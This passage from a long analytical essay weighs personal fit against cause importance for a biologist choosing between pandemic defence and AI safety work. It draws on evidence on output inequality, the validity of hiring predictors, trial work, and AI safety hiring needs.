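The first three rows of the table convert the standard deviations from Hunter and colleagues, assuming output is log-normal. The next two use the physicists' figures, and the last is an invented case.

| Job or measure | σ | Output of top 10% | Output of top 1% | 90th percentile ÷ median | Fit at the 90th percentile |
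|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-complexity jobs | 0.19 | 14% | 1.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Medium-complexity jobs | 0.31 | 17% | 2.2% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| High-complexity jobs | 0.45 | 20% | 3.1% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Physicists' papers | 0.57 | 24% | 4.0% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Physicists' citations | 0.87 | 34% | 7.2% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Invented, very unequal job | 1.28 | 50% | 15% | 5.2 | 2.3 |

The last column rises slowly because fit is measured relative to the average, which a few extremely productive people pull up. If output is log-normal, the fit of someone at the 90th percentile peaks at about 2.3, when σ is 1.28, and falls as σ increases further. The Y Combinator figures correspond to a σ of about 3, so on this curve a company that did better than 90% of the others would be worth about half the average.

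If two fields are equally unequal, the fit ratio is

F = e^(σ(X_B − X_A)).

A biologist at the 90th percentile of candidates in pandemic defence and at the median in AI safety has an F of 1.8 if output in both fields varies as much as in the average high-complexity job, and 3.0 if it varies as much as physicists' citations. Someone at the same percentile in both fields has an F of 1 if the fields have the same σ. If σ is instead 0.87 in AI safety and 0.45 in the other cause, a person at the 90th percentile in both has an F of about 0.8, which favours AI safety, while a person at the median in both has an F of about 1.3. This is because people near the top of a more unequal field are further above its average, and a typical entrant is further below it.

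In the summary of the review, 80,000 Hours suggests that in fields such as research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could raise expected output several-fold. Compared with the physicists at the 80th percentile, those at the 90th have about 1.5 times as many citations, and those at the 95th have about twice as many. For output to triple between the 80th and 95th percentiles, σ would have to be nearly 1.4.

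Claims that the best people are ten times as productive as the average need similar care. Daniel and Todd note that people often say this of programmers, and they think some software engineers have ten times the output of others. About one person in a thousand would produce ten times the average if output varied as much as physicists' citations do, but fewer than one in ten million would if it varied as much as it does in a typical high-complexity job. An F of 10 is therefore possible, but few people could reach it by being exceptionally productive. More often, people would reach it by being very poor at the alternative. For example, someone who would produce a fifth of the average in AI safety needs to produce only twice the average elsewhere.

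### The dispute over power laws

The log-normal curve is disputed. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance follows a power law, a curve on which doubling the level of output always cuts the number of people who reach it by the same factor. Extreme performers are much more common on such a curve, and in the heaviest-tailed versions the average never stabilizes as the sample grows. If research output had no stable average, fit would be nearly meaningless, because it is calculated by dividing by the average.

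"The Best and the Rest" used 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Its largest study counted researchers' articles in the five leading journals of each of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. It fitted a normal curve and a power law to the counts in each field. The average misfit was about 24,000 for the power law and more than 44 trillion for the normal curve.

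Fitting the data better than a normal curve is weak evidence for a power law here. The sample included only researchers with at least one article in a leading journal, and its 490,185 researchers averaged just under two publications each (943,224 in total). Most must have been at or near the minimum of one, so a symmetrical curve could not fit. The test included no other skewed curve, and a log-normal or an exponential might have fit as well as the power law.

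Other psychologists objected to the choice of measure. Beck, Beatty and Sackett defined performance as what employees do rather than what results from it, and concluded that it is normally distributed. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues point out in *Cumulative Advantage* (2016) that the three accepted that the variables in the 2012 study were far from normal. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what "performance" means. In basketball, for example, points per minute on court are not heavy-tailed, but a career total also depends on how many minutes a coach gives each player. *The Elusive Linkage Between CEO Pay and Corporate Performance* (2017), a reply to a study of chief executives by Aguinis and others, raises a further problem with measuring results. It accepts that the study's hypotheses are probably true, but argues that outside conditions affect company results too much for the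 data to establish a power law in chief executives' performance.

Aguinis then helped to overturn the stronger version of his own claim in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017), which compared how well seven curves fit 229 samples. A pure power law fit best in five samples (2%), the log-normal in 6% and the normal curve in 5%. In 75%, the best fit was an exponential curve or a power law with an exponential cut-off, which looks like a power law up to some level and then falls away quickly. The method put the log-normal at a disadvantage, because when the statistics could not separate two curves, the researchers chose the one that can take fewer shapes, and they classed the log-normal as flexible. They defended this rule with simulated data, in which the full method identified the right curve 91% of the time, against 58% without the rule.

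The log-normal did better in the most recent comparison. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) studied German fighter aces of the Second World War, American biologists and computer scientists with government research grants, American Olympic swimmers and French Olympic fencers. A log-normal fit the upper tail best in all five full data sets, ahead of a power law and a geometric curve, the whole-number version of an exponential. A power law fit best only in some periods, such as American swimming from 1980 to 2016, when Michael Phelps and a few others won an exceptional share of the medals. Zhukov and colleagues did not test a power law with a cut-off, so their result is compatible with much of what Joo and colleagues found.

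Biologists who won their first grants between 1996 and 2000 were an exception in the other direction, with the geometric curve fitting best. The budget of the National Institutes of Health was doubling at about that time, and grants became easier to win. Funding for AI safety and biosecurity is also expanding rapidly, so the number of grants a person has won may be a poorer guide than usual to their productivity. The study also covered only people who had already succeeded, with at least two grants or five aerial victories, so it cannot show how much successful scientists differ from typical applicants.

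The remaining dispute matters little for most career decisions. On an exponential curve, the top 10% produce 33% of output, almost the same as the physicists' 34%. The curves differ more at the extreme, where the top one in 10,000 would produce 0.1% of the total on the exponential and 0.2% among the physicists. Someone deciding whether they are at the 60th or the 90th percentile needs a good estimate of the spread much more than the exact shape of the tail.

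### Why output becomes unequal

Output can be unequal because several abilities multiply together. A scientist's total citations are the number of papers they write times the average citations per paper. Among the physicists, σ is 0.57 for the number of papers and about 0.46 for the part of citations per paper that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to the scientist. If the two were independent, their product would have a σ of 0.73, larger than either. Luck and a slight tendency for prolific physicists to be better cited account for the rest of the 0.87 for total citations.

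Multiplying abilities together does not always produce a heavy-tailed distribution of output. In the discussion of the review by Daniel and Todd, one commenter multiplied two abilities that each vary as much as IQ scores, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 1% produced only 1.6% of the total. Matching the spread of physicists' citations this way would take about 34 independent abilities. Output is usually even more equal when contributions add up instead of multiplying.

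Small differences in skill can lead to much larger differences in output when a project fails if any one step fails. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a project has 20 steps, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such projects, while someone who gets each right 95% of the time finishes 36%, almost three times as many.

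Scale and past success also matter. A writer can sell another million copies of a book without rewriting it, whereas a cook has to prepare every meal. Success can also bring opportunities that lead to more success, a process known as cumulative advantage. Aguinis and colleagues give the example of a receiver in American football who catches more passes because the quarterback has learned to throw to him, even if he gets no faster or more skilled. Across their 229 data sets, tails were heavier where each further unit of output took less to produce than the one before, where a few people could take most of the opportunities and where workers had more autonomy. Tails were lighter where output had a ceiling. These are associations across kinds of job, and Daniel and Todd had doubts about the statistics behind them, though they found the pattern plausible on other grounds.

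Luck can produce the same inequality even when people don't differ in ability. The random part of a single physics paper's citations has a σ of about 0.96, twice the spread of the ability factor. Luck averages out over many papers, but on those figures, differences in ability outweigh it in a physicist's average citations per paper only after six or seven papers. The typical physicist in the sample wrote about 28. Someone in existential-risk research whose reputation rests on two influential reports may owe more of it to luck than to skill, and only the part due to skill belongs in f.

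### Which jobs in existential-risk work are likely to be unequal

None of these data sets covers existential-risk jobs, so the best way to estimate how much output varies in them is to consider which of these mechanisms operate in each kind of work.

Research has most of the features that make people's output differ widely. A good method for testing AI systems, or a cheap way to detect new pathogens, can spread to every laboratory at little extra cost. Researchers also have considerable freedom to choose their questions, and a poor choice can waste excellent technical work. The physicists' citations are a reasonable starting point for σ here, though they reflect luck and fame as well as skill.

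Policy work often resembles the 20-step project. An adviser has to identify a workable measure, draft it well, reach the right official at the right time and keep it intact through negotiation. An official who gets good advice will also trust the adviser more and ask again. But a policy success usually has many contributors and depends on events, so large differences in results don't necessarily mean large differences between the advisers.

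Many operations tasks have a ceiling. Payroll that is correct every month cannot get much better, which suggests a σ closer to that of ordinary jobs. An operations manager can still have a large effect through other people, since making 20 researchers 5% more productive adds the equivalent of one more researcher. An engineer's impact depends on whether others can copy their work. An engineer who designs a new respirator can protect millions of people, while one who maintains a single laboratory's equipment mainly helps that laboratory.

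If this is right, fit should matter more to researchers than to the generalists whom Cotra urged to consider biosecurity. Between the 90th percentile and the median, F would be about 3 for researchers if their output varies as much as physicists' does, but only 1.5 to 1.8 for generalists in medium- or high-complexity jobs. Based on staff numbers and Cotra's midpoint risks, G is about 1.8 for biosecurity, so even a strong advantage would leave a generalist close to indifferent.

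### Citations, company value and good done

F should compare how much good people do, but most of the evidence measures something else. Citations can exaggerate differences because papers that are already cited attract more citations. Suppose two teams independently invent the same test for a new pathogen, and one publishes a week earlier. That team may get nearly all the credit, though its work gave the world the test only a week sooner. If the other team had needed five more years, the first team's contribution would have been much larger, but its citation count might have been the same.

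A commenter on the review argued that even if the best scientist in a field receives 1,000 more citations than a good colleague, a funder should not necessarily pay correspondingly more for the best scientist's work, because the colleague's work may be nearly as good and the best scientist may build on it. Company value has a different weakness: it measures what investors expect to earn, which leaves out benefits to people who don't pay the company and harms to people it doesn't compensate.

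The usual measures can also understate how much people differ in the good they do. Daniel replied to critics that early work may help to build a whole field without receiving credit for it, and that talent may matter more in founding an organisation or working on a poorly defined question than in ordinary academic research. He suggested that success in some AI safety work may depend on influencing a single company such as DeepMind. Someone who could do that would achieve far more than someone of almost equal ability who narrowly failed.

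Each person's share of total output is no longer a meaningful measure when some work does harm. Citations and sales cannot fall below zero, but a badly judged nuclear policy or a paper that helps someone build a weapon can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose nine people each do one unit of good and a tenth person does eight units of harm. The total is one unit, so each of the nine has produced 100% of it. Daniel and Todd acknowledge that shares of a total are easy to interpret only when every value is positive. In policy and in dangerous areas of biology, avoiding serious harm can matter more to fit than producing many useful results.

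### AI assistance

Almost all of this evidence describes work done before AI assistants were widely used. The data on physicists end in 2010, and the data on grants end in 2016. AI assistants could narrow or widen the differences in what people produce, depending on which part of the job they take over.

If an AI system does 15 of the 20 steps in the earlier example equally reliably for both workers, the one who is right 95% of the time and the one who is right 90% of the time differ only on the other five. The ratio between their chances of getting every step right falls from almost 3 to 1.3. If AI systems instead let each person supervise many projects at once, the ratio between their total output can grow. A worker with better judgement who can oversee ten projects, when a colleague can oversee only five, has twice the advantage they had on a single project.

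The effect on F depends on whether the assistance replaces field-specific knowledge or transferable skill. If an AI system supplies most of the machine learning knowledge that a biologist lacks, the biologist's f_A rises and F falls towards 1, which makes G more important. If it supplies textbook knowledge in every field but not the practical judgement gained in fifteen years in a virology laboratory, that experience could account for more of the remaining difference between workers, and F could rise.

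## Predicting how well you would do in each field

A biologist choosing a field now cannot know how productive they will be in either one. Large differences between people in the same job matter to this choice only if something the biologist can observe today, such as grades, publications or a month of trial work, helps predict how productive they will be. Lottery winnings are extremely unequal, for example, but every ticket has the same chance of winning, so nobody has a reason to prefer one ticket to another. Daniel and Todd extend the example to players who buy different numbers of tickets. Each player's expected winnings are then proportional to the number of tickets they buy, however large the jackpot is.

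Luck also widens the spread of scientists' results without widening the spread of forecasts. The fits in the rule F > G should therefore be expected fits, averaged over the outcomes still possible for someone with the same record. 80,000 Hours guesses that future output is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, but less so than past output suggests.

### What employers can predict

Employers face the same problem when they choose between applicants, and psychologists have studied their methods for about a century. They rate each method by its predictive validity, the correlation between an assessment and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the assessment is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. If assessment and performance both follow normal curves, the higher-scoring of two random applicants turns out to be the better worker two times in three at a validity of 0.5, but only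 six times in ten at 0.3.

80,000 Hours relies on a 2016 review by Frank Schmidt and colleagues, in which the best predictors had validities of about 0.5–0.65. Tests of general mental ability came first at 0.65 and job interviews second at 0.58. Daniel and Todd found that psychologists disagreed sharply about the validity of mental ability tests. One earlier analysis had put it at 0.51 and another at 0.22, largely because they corrected the data differently.

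Most of the older validities are probably too high. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restate the results of their 2022 reanalysis and explain where the earlier reviews went wrong. An employer who hires only applicants with high test scores ends up with staff whose scores are all similar, so the test seems to predict less among them than it would among all applicants. Reviewers correct for this narrowing, known as range restriction, by raising the correlation.

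The correction makes sense for studies that tested applicants and followed up the ones who got the job. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, whose employers had almost never used that test to hire them, so the range of their scores had narrowed very little. Reviewers applied the large correction to these studies too, which inflated the averages.

| Method of assessment | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate |
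|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Interests | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A later analysis of 113 studies from this century lowered the figure for mental ability again, to 0.23. The paper suggests that modern jobs depend more on teamwork than the manufacturing jobs that dominated the older data.

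Some psychologists reject the revision. Ones and Viswesvaran, along with Oh and colleagues, dispute its premise that reviewers cannot assume a correction derived from applicants also holds for current staff. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* defends that premise with the standard correction formulas. Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can be serious among current staff, but only if the test correlates above 0.70 with whatever the employer used to choose them and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten. They think it implausible that the typical study met both conditions.

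The revision lowers the validity of single methods much more than that of several methods combined. Six common methods used together have a validity of 0.61 on the new figures, down from 0.66. Someone who gathers several kinds of evidence about themselves might therefore reach a validity of about 0.5, while someone who relies on a single impression should assume 0.3 or less. These figures are averages, and the validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings.

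Evidence about the particular job now looks more useful than evidence about general talent. This matters even more when choosing between fields than when hiring, because general ability cancels out of F.

Years of experience predict performance poorly in hiring studies, but these studies compare people who hold or seek the same job. They show that a virologist with fifteen years' experience is often no better than one with eight. They do not compare either virologist with a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory, so they do not show that laboratory experience is worthless.

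### Early success and later work

Research careers leave a public record, so forecasts about them can be checked decades later. One study that Daniel and Todd describe followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students scored out of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. Over ten points, that compounds to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. The association was almost as strong among contestants from the same year who earned their doctorates at the same university.

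A scientist's early papers also help somewhat to predict later success. Sinatra and colleagues, whose data on physicists provided the earlier citation figures, estimated each scientist's ability from how often others cited their first papers. This estimate identified future Nobel prizewinners better than total citations did, while the number of papers alone did barely better than chance. Still, among scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, forecasts from the first 20 missed the later h-index, a measure that combines publications and citations, by more than two standard deviations in about 40% of cases. The method also requires ten years of citations for each paper, so an estimate based on someone's first six years of work is not available until year sixteen, which is too late for most career decisions.

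Evidence from the top of several fields seems to contradict these results. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed the development of leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, and concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are mostly different people. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* puts the figure at about 90%. According to The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers*, the review covered 34,839 top adult performers and found that, at the highest levels, performers with higher peaks tended to have done worse early on.

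Early success can still be a good sign. If 10% of young stars became top adult performers, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else who takes up the activity, young stars would be 1,000 times as likely to reach the top. The negative association also comes from comparing world-class performers with each other, whereas a biologist choosing a job needs to know whether they will be at the 50th or the 90th percentile of ordinary professionals. For them, the review is mainly a reason not to treat a slow start as final. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to judge their long-term potential by how fast they are improving rather than by their recent level.

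### From validity to expected fit

The log-normal curve makes it possible to turn a validity into an expected fit. As before, a person's output is e^(σX), where X is their eventual position on a standard normal curve. Beforehand, they know only that they score z standard deviations above the average candidate on some predictor. Let ρ be the correlation between the predictor and X. The best guess for X is then ρz, and the uncertainty around that guess has a variance of 1 − ρ². Averaging output over the uncertainty gives

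exp(ρσz + (1 − ρ²)σ²/2).

The average output of all candidates is exp(σ²/2). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the expected fit:

f = exp(ρσz − ρ²σ²/2).

This is the earlier formula for fit with ρσ in place of σ, so a forecast with a validity of 0.5 halves the spread. If σ is 1.28, for example, the most productive 10% of people produce half of all output, but the 10% with the best forecasts produce only 26%.

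A σ of 1.28 is high. It fits a study of expert performance that 80,000 Hours quotes, in which the most prolific 10% supply about half of all contributions. Suppose, for illustration, that both fields are this unequal and that the biologist's evidence has a validity of 0.5 in each. They are at the 95th percentile of candidates for pandemic defence, where z is 1.645, and one standard deviation below average for AI safety. Their expected fits are

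f_B = exp(0.64 × 1.645 − 0.205) = 2.3

f_A = exp(0.64 × (−1) − 0.205) = 0.43.

F is therefore about 5.4. The table repeats the calculation for the same person with weaker evidence and for jobs in which performance varies less, using the σ of physicists' citations (0.87) and of the average high-complexity job (0.45).

| σ | Validity | Expected fit at the 95th percentile | Expected fit one standard deviation below average | F |
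|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 0.31 | 9.0 |
| 1.28 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 5.4 |
| 1.28 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| 0.87 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.4 |

With a validity of 0.3, about what a single test achieves, F falls from 5.4 to 2.8 in the most unequal job. In the least unequal job, F is only 1.4, even though this person looks excellent in one field and weak in the other.

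The true validity for a career in research or policy could be higher or lower than these figures. Hiring studies compare assessments with measures of overall job performance, often a supervisor's rating, whereas F depends on the good a person does over decades. Daniel and Todd are more optimistic about complex work. In their toy example, output is the product of 100 traits, only 50 of which are measurable. If all the traits vary equally and independently, ρ is the square root of a half, or 0.71. But they say their belief in large, predictable differences rests more on general impressions of the world than on the studies they reviewed.

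Ignoring the shrinkage can lead to the wrong choice. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who expects to be average in one option and in the top 30% in another. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, the second option could be better even when the first is up to twice as valuable. This holds only if the person is certain to end up in the top 30%. Someone who scores in the top 30% on a predictor with a validity of 0.5 can expect to produce about 1.5 times the average, so the second option is better only when the first is less than 1.5 times as valuable.

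The formula also applies to a field the person has never tried. When the evidence has no predictive value, ρ is 0 and the expected fit is 1, the average, whatever the score. A biologist who did badly in one programming course has only weak evidence of poor fit and should lower their estimate of f_A only a little. But the average is for people likely to take the job. If most of them already know machine learning and the biologist does not, the biologist has good evidence of being below average, at least until they catch up.

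### Why very large ratios are rare

Few people turn out to produce ten times the average, and even fewer can be predicted to do so. With a σ of 1.28 and a validity of 0.5, someone needs a predictor score with a z of about 3.9 to have an expected fit of 10, and roughly one person in 20,000 scores that high. With a validity of 0.3, the required z is 6.2, which about one person in three billion reaches.

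A tenfold F is still more likely to come from weakness in the other field. On the first set of assumptions, someone at the 95th percentile for pandemic defence has an F of 10 if they are about two standard deviations below average for AI safety, which is true of about one candidate in 40. Even in the example where F was 5.4, weakness in AI safety contributed as much as strength in pandemic defence. The biologist's expected output is the average multiplied by 2.3 in pandemic defence and divided by 2.3 in AI safety, although they are further from the average candidate in pandemic defence. People with a very high F may therefore have no choice to make, because no AI safety employer would hire them.

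Talent could hardly explain the hundredfold difference that 80,000 Hours saw between the senior development-policy post and the junior technology-policy one. On the same assumptions, the person's scores in the two fields would have to be 7.2 standard deviations apart, for instance 3.6 above average in one and 3.6 below in the other. Seniority must therefore account for nearly all of the difference. A senior official may set the terms of a large programme, while a new analyst drafts notes for someone else to approve.

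Rank and access are also easier to predict than talent. A job offer usually makes clear how much money and how many staff the person will control, so estimates of rank and access should be adjusted less towards the average than estimates of ability. The advisers' figure was still only an impression, and 80,000 Hours published no calculation to support it.

Access can even come from success in an unrelated career. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model. She spoke to experts who thought nuclear energy was necessary to tackle climate change but were afraid to promote it because it was unpopular. Boemeke knew less about the subject than they did, but she used her social media following to promote it.

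### Estimating fit and testing it

80,000 Hours recommends first projecting a person's track record in similar work forward, using base rates (the success rates of people in a comparable position). For example, if half of a graduate class goes on to academic careers, someone in the top quarter of the class might expect to land in the top half of academics. Their true prospects are slightly worse, because some of their earlier success was probably luck. They can then adjust the estimate by asking which traits most drive success in the field and whether they have them.

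The next step is to ask experienced people, especially those who have chosen candidates for that kind of job and will be honest. Experts can sometimes judge prospects well. Daniel and Todd cite a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a fee. Many inventors went ahead despite poor ratings, so the forecasts could be checked. Of the highest-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, while none of the lowest-rated did. One adviser's opinion is much weaker evidence than that record, so 80,000 Hours warns against giving any single view too much weight. Structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones, so it may also help to ask people in both fields the same written questions instead of chatting informally with each.

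After that, a person can try the work itself, starting with the cheapest tests. 80,000 Hours suggests a ladder:

- one or two hours of reading about the career;
- a two-hour conversation with someone in the field;
- about 20 hours spent talking to three more people and reading a book or two;
- a project of one to four weeks;
- a placement, internship or course lasting 2–24 months.

The biologist's project might be to repeat a small published experiment on a language model, or to write a policy memo and ask a specialist to criticise it. They can stop testing a path once they learn that it is definitely wrong for them. Otherwise, 80,000 Hours recommends testing until their best guess stops changing, then taking a job for a few years as a longer experiment.

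Suppose, using invented figures, that the biologist has an expected fit of 1.5 in pandemic defence, knows almost nothing about their fit for AI safety and thinks that G is 1.8. Their expected fit for AI safety is 1, so moving there is worth 1.8 and staying is worth 1.5. If AI safety output varies as much as physicists' citations and a trial has a validity of 0.5, choosing after the trial raises the expected value from 1.8 to about 1.96. That 9% gain is equivalent to more than two and a half extra years of work over a 30-year career, much more than the few months a trial would take.

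A beginner's first trial can be misleading. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and knowledge tests are generally unsuitable for jobs where people learn the skills after they start. A biologist's results in their first month of machine learning mostly reflect what they haven't learned yet. How fast they improve between the first month and the third is better evidence of long-run fit. General mental ability may also be more informative here than in the table of validities, since it has long been a strong predictor of how well people do in training. But nobody has yet rechecked that finding for the correction error.

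### Errors in judging one's own fit

Enthusiasm for a cause is some evidence that you suit it, but many people treat it as proof. Someone who studied climate policy and cares about it may conclude that their fit is excellent and that climate work must therefore be the best thing they can do. In the 2022 estimates, the validity of interests rose from 0.10 to 0.24. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from a professional society of work psychologists, attributes the rise to a better definition. The older figure related a general interest, such as an artistic one, to overall job performance, while the newer one measures how closely a person's interests match the demands of a particular job. How well that match predicts performance varies widely, and in some settings it has no predictive value. The match also concerns daily tasks, and you can care about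 pandemics without enjoying the statistical analysis of sewage samples.

80,000 Hours thinks a lack of excitement should make a person hesitate, because few people can sustain the effort that high performance requires in work they dislike. It does not regard gut-level excitement as a reliable sign of success, and instead looks for strengths in activities that feel like work to most people but not to the person concerned.

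Choosing the wrong comparison group can distort F more than any test score. Suppose a biologist would be an average AI safety researcher but compares themselves with the most successful tenth, because those are the people whose papers they have read. If output is as unequal as physicists' citations, people in that tenth produce 3.4 times the average, so the biologist will put f_A at about 0.3 instead of 1 and overestimate F more than threefold. Making the same mistake about pandemic defence would cancel the error, but they probably won't make it there because they know dozens of ordinary virologists.

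Some people give up after a few rejections, which are only weak evidence of poor fit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong candidate gets an offer from 10% of applications and a weak one from 2%, and that someone thinks they are equally likely to be either. After three rejections, the chance that they are strong falls only from 50% to 44%. After 20, it is about 15%. The later rejections count for less if they have a common cause, such as a badly written CV, and a rejection after a long work test is more informative than one from an employer who only glanced at the form. Even careful employers make many mistakes, since a validity of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

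People disagree about the usual direction of these errors. Some effective altruists argue that most people in their movement give too much weight to fit and prior experience when they choose a problem. One reason they give is that every problem needs several kinds of work. A person who dislikes research may still be good at policy, operations or fundraising for AI safety, so f_A should describe their best role in the field, not the first one that comes to mind. They also argue that newcomers can reach the frontier of a young field fairly quickly. And nobody else can check a person's estimate of their own fit, so motivated reasoning can easily distort it.

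Others worry that very able people rule themselves out of AI safety because they feel like impostors, and that a single rejection from a training programme confirms their fears. At least one organisation in the field words its decisions to encourage applicants who might take a rejection too seriously, and to nudge others towards work that may suit them better.

Neither side has measured how common these mistakes are, and both could be right. A biologist who overrates their fit for familiar work and also feels like an impostor in AI safety makes two errors that push F upwards. Someone drawn to AI safety by its status among their friends makes the opposite error. Both people can protect themselves by writing down, before a trial begins, which results would change their mind.

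### When poor fit does harm

The formula for expected fit cannot represent harm, because e^(σX) is always above zero. In this model, the worst possible candidate achieves almost nothing. That is roughly true of a researcher whose papers nobody uses, since poor fit in such a job mainly wastes the person's own time. But in nuclear policy or dangerous areas of biology, someone who is a poor fit can leave the world worse off.

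Suppose an adviser has a nine in ten chance of doing one unit of good over a career and a one in ten chance of doing 15 units of harm. The expected result is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 units. The rule F > G then fails, because deriving it required dividing by a positive f_A. If f_A is negative, any useful job in another cause is better, and a larger G strengthens the case against AI safety because mistakes there would matter more.

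How often this happens is unknown. Daniel and Todd observe that damage from earthquakes and wars is heavy-tailed, but that data on harm done by individuals are scarce. If that harm is also heavy-tailed, a few people could cause most of it, and their ordinary work might look competent beforehand.

Short trials are poor at detecting rare mistakes. Someone with a one in ten chance of causing serious harm each year would get through a three-month trial without incident about 97% of the time. References from colleagues who have seen the person handle sensitive information, or change course after a warning, cover a longer period. Anyone who doubts their own judgement also has reason to start in a role where experienced people review the work before it is released, even if a more senior post is on offer. The authority that multiplied the value of the development-policy job would multiply the damage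 from a bad decision by the same amount.

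## Finding AI safety work that fits, and the cost of retraining

Since f_A should describe the biologist's best role in AI safety, it depends partly on how many kinds of AI safety work they consider. Employers in the field hire policy advisers, security engineers, recruiters, writers and people who understand pathogens, as well as researchers.

Suppose there are six kinds of AI safety work and the biologist's scores for them are unrelated. The highest of six such scores is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If output varies as much as physicists' citations and the scores have a validity of 0.5, the biologist's expected fit is about 1.6 in the role where they score highest, compared with 1 in a random role. Real scores are related, because a well-organised person tends to do better in all six roles, so searching widely helps less than this. The biologist should also search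 pandemic defence just as widely, because considering six roles in one cause and one in the other will give a misleading F.

### The case that nearly everyone should choose AI

In 2022 some longtermists, who believe that most of the value at stake in our choices lies in the far future, argued that poor fit should rarely keep anyone out of AI safety work. They expected advanced AI to turn out either extremely good or extremely bad, and thought no other cause had comparable stakes. They accepted that each extra worker achieves less as a field grows, but still expected work on AI to remain far more valuable than work on the next-best cause.

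They added that AI safety work needs such a wide range of skills that almost anyone can help. Someone who doesn't suit research could coach researchers, manage their projects, organise local groups, build influence in politics or write realistic fiction about advanced AI. A biologist could study evolution for clues about how training shapes an AI system. On this view, even most biologists who want to do as much good as possible should work on AI, as should perhaps 19 in 20 longtermists overall. A critic replied that someone very well suited to nuclear work might still reduce existential risk more by doing that work.

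The argument depends on a very large G. Its supporters thought a pandemic could hardly cause extinction, because about 1,000 survivors might be enough to rebuild the population. Cotra's estimate of 1–3% for biological risk, or Ord's 1 in 30, gives a much smaller gap. The figure of 19 in 20 also depends on constant returns for the first few thousand workers. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, the field's growth from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 reduced the value of one more worker to 36% of its 2022 level.

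The other half of the argument, that nearly everyone can find AI safety work that suits them, can be tested against hiring evidence from 2025 and 2026.

### Which skills employers lack

In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek counted the skills that 80,000 Hours attached to AI safety and security vacancies on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research appeared in 43% of them, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21%, and operations and information security in 19% each. Outreach appeared in 7%, and law and finance in about 1% each. The range of skills is wide, as the longtermists said, but some appear in very few vacancies, and the mix depends on the employer.

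| Employer | Vacancies | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

These counts show how often employers advertise for a skill, not how hard the skill is to find. They also miss posts that employers fill privately, and senior posts are probably the most likely to be missing. Over half of the vacancies in public institutions came from one employer, the UK's AI Security Institute.

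Technical research has plenty of beginners and too few people to supervise them. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the hiring evidence, Zurek expects 2,000–2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, even though many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations mostly hired people who could choose good research questions and work alone from the start, because senior researchers had little time for mentoring. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports the same preference. The organisations MATS spoke to also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it.

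A biologist who retrains as a junior researcher would therefore join the most crowded part of the field. But someone who has run a laboratory may already be good at choosing questions and designing experiments. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in the 2023 Cold Takes essay *Jobs that can help with the most important century* that he had seen people switch from fields such as physics and succeed in alignment research extremely quickly, though he did not say how many others had tried and failed.

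An experienced biologist may be better suited to managing AI safety research than to doing it. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research managers as a substantial bottleneck and says they often don't need to be great researchers. They need some familiarity with the research, management experience, and strong interpersonal skills. A biologist who has supervised ten doctoral students may have more of these than a recent computer science graduate.

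Other management and operations jobs are also hard to fill. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys of employers, one of them run by 80,000 Hours, in which senior posts such as chief operating officer and chief of staff were the hardest to fill. Some organisers of training programmes report that a non-research vacancy often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the basic requirements. They were launching a programme for generalists, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

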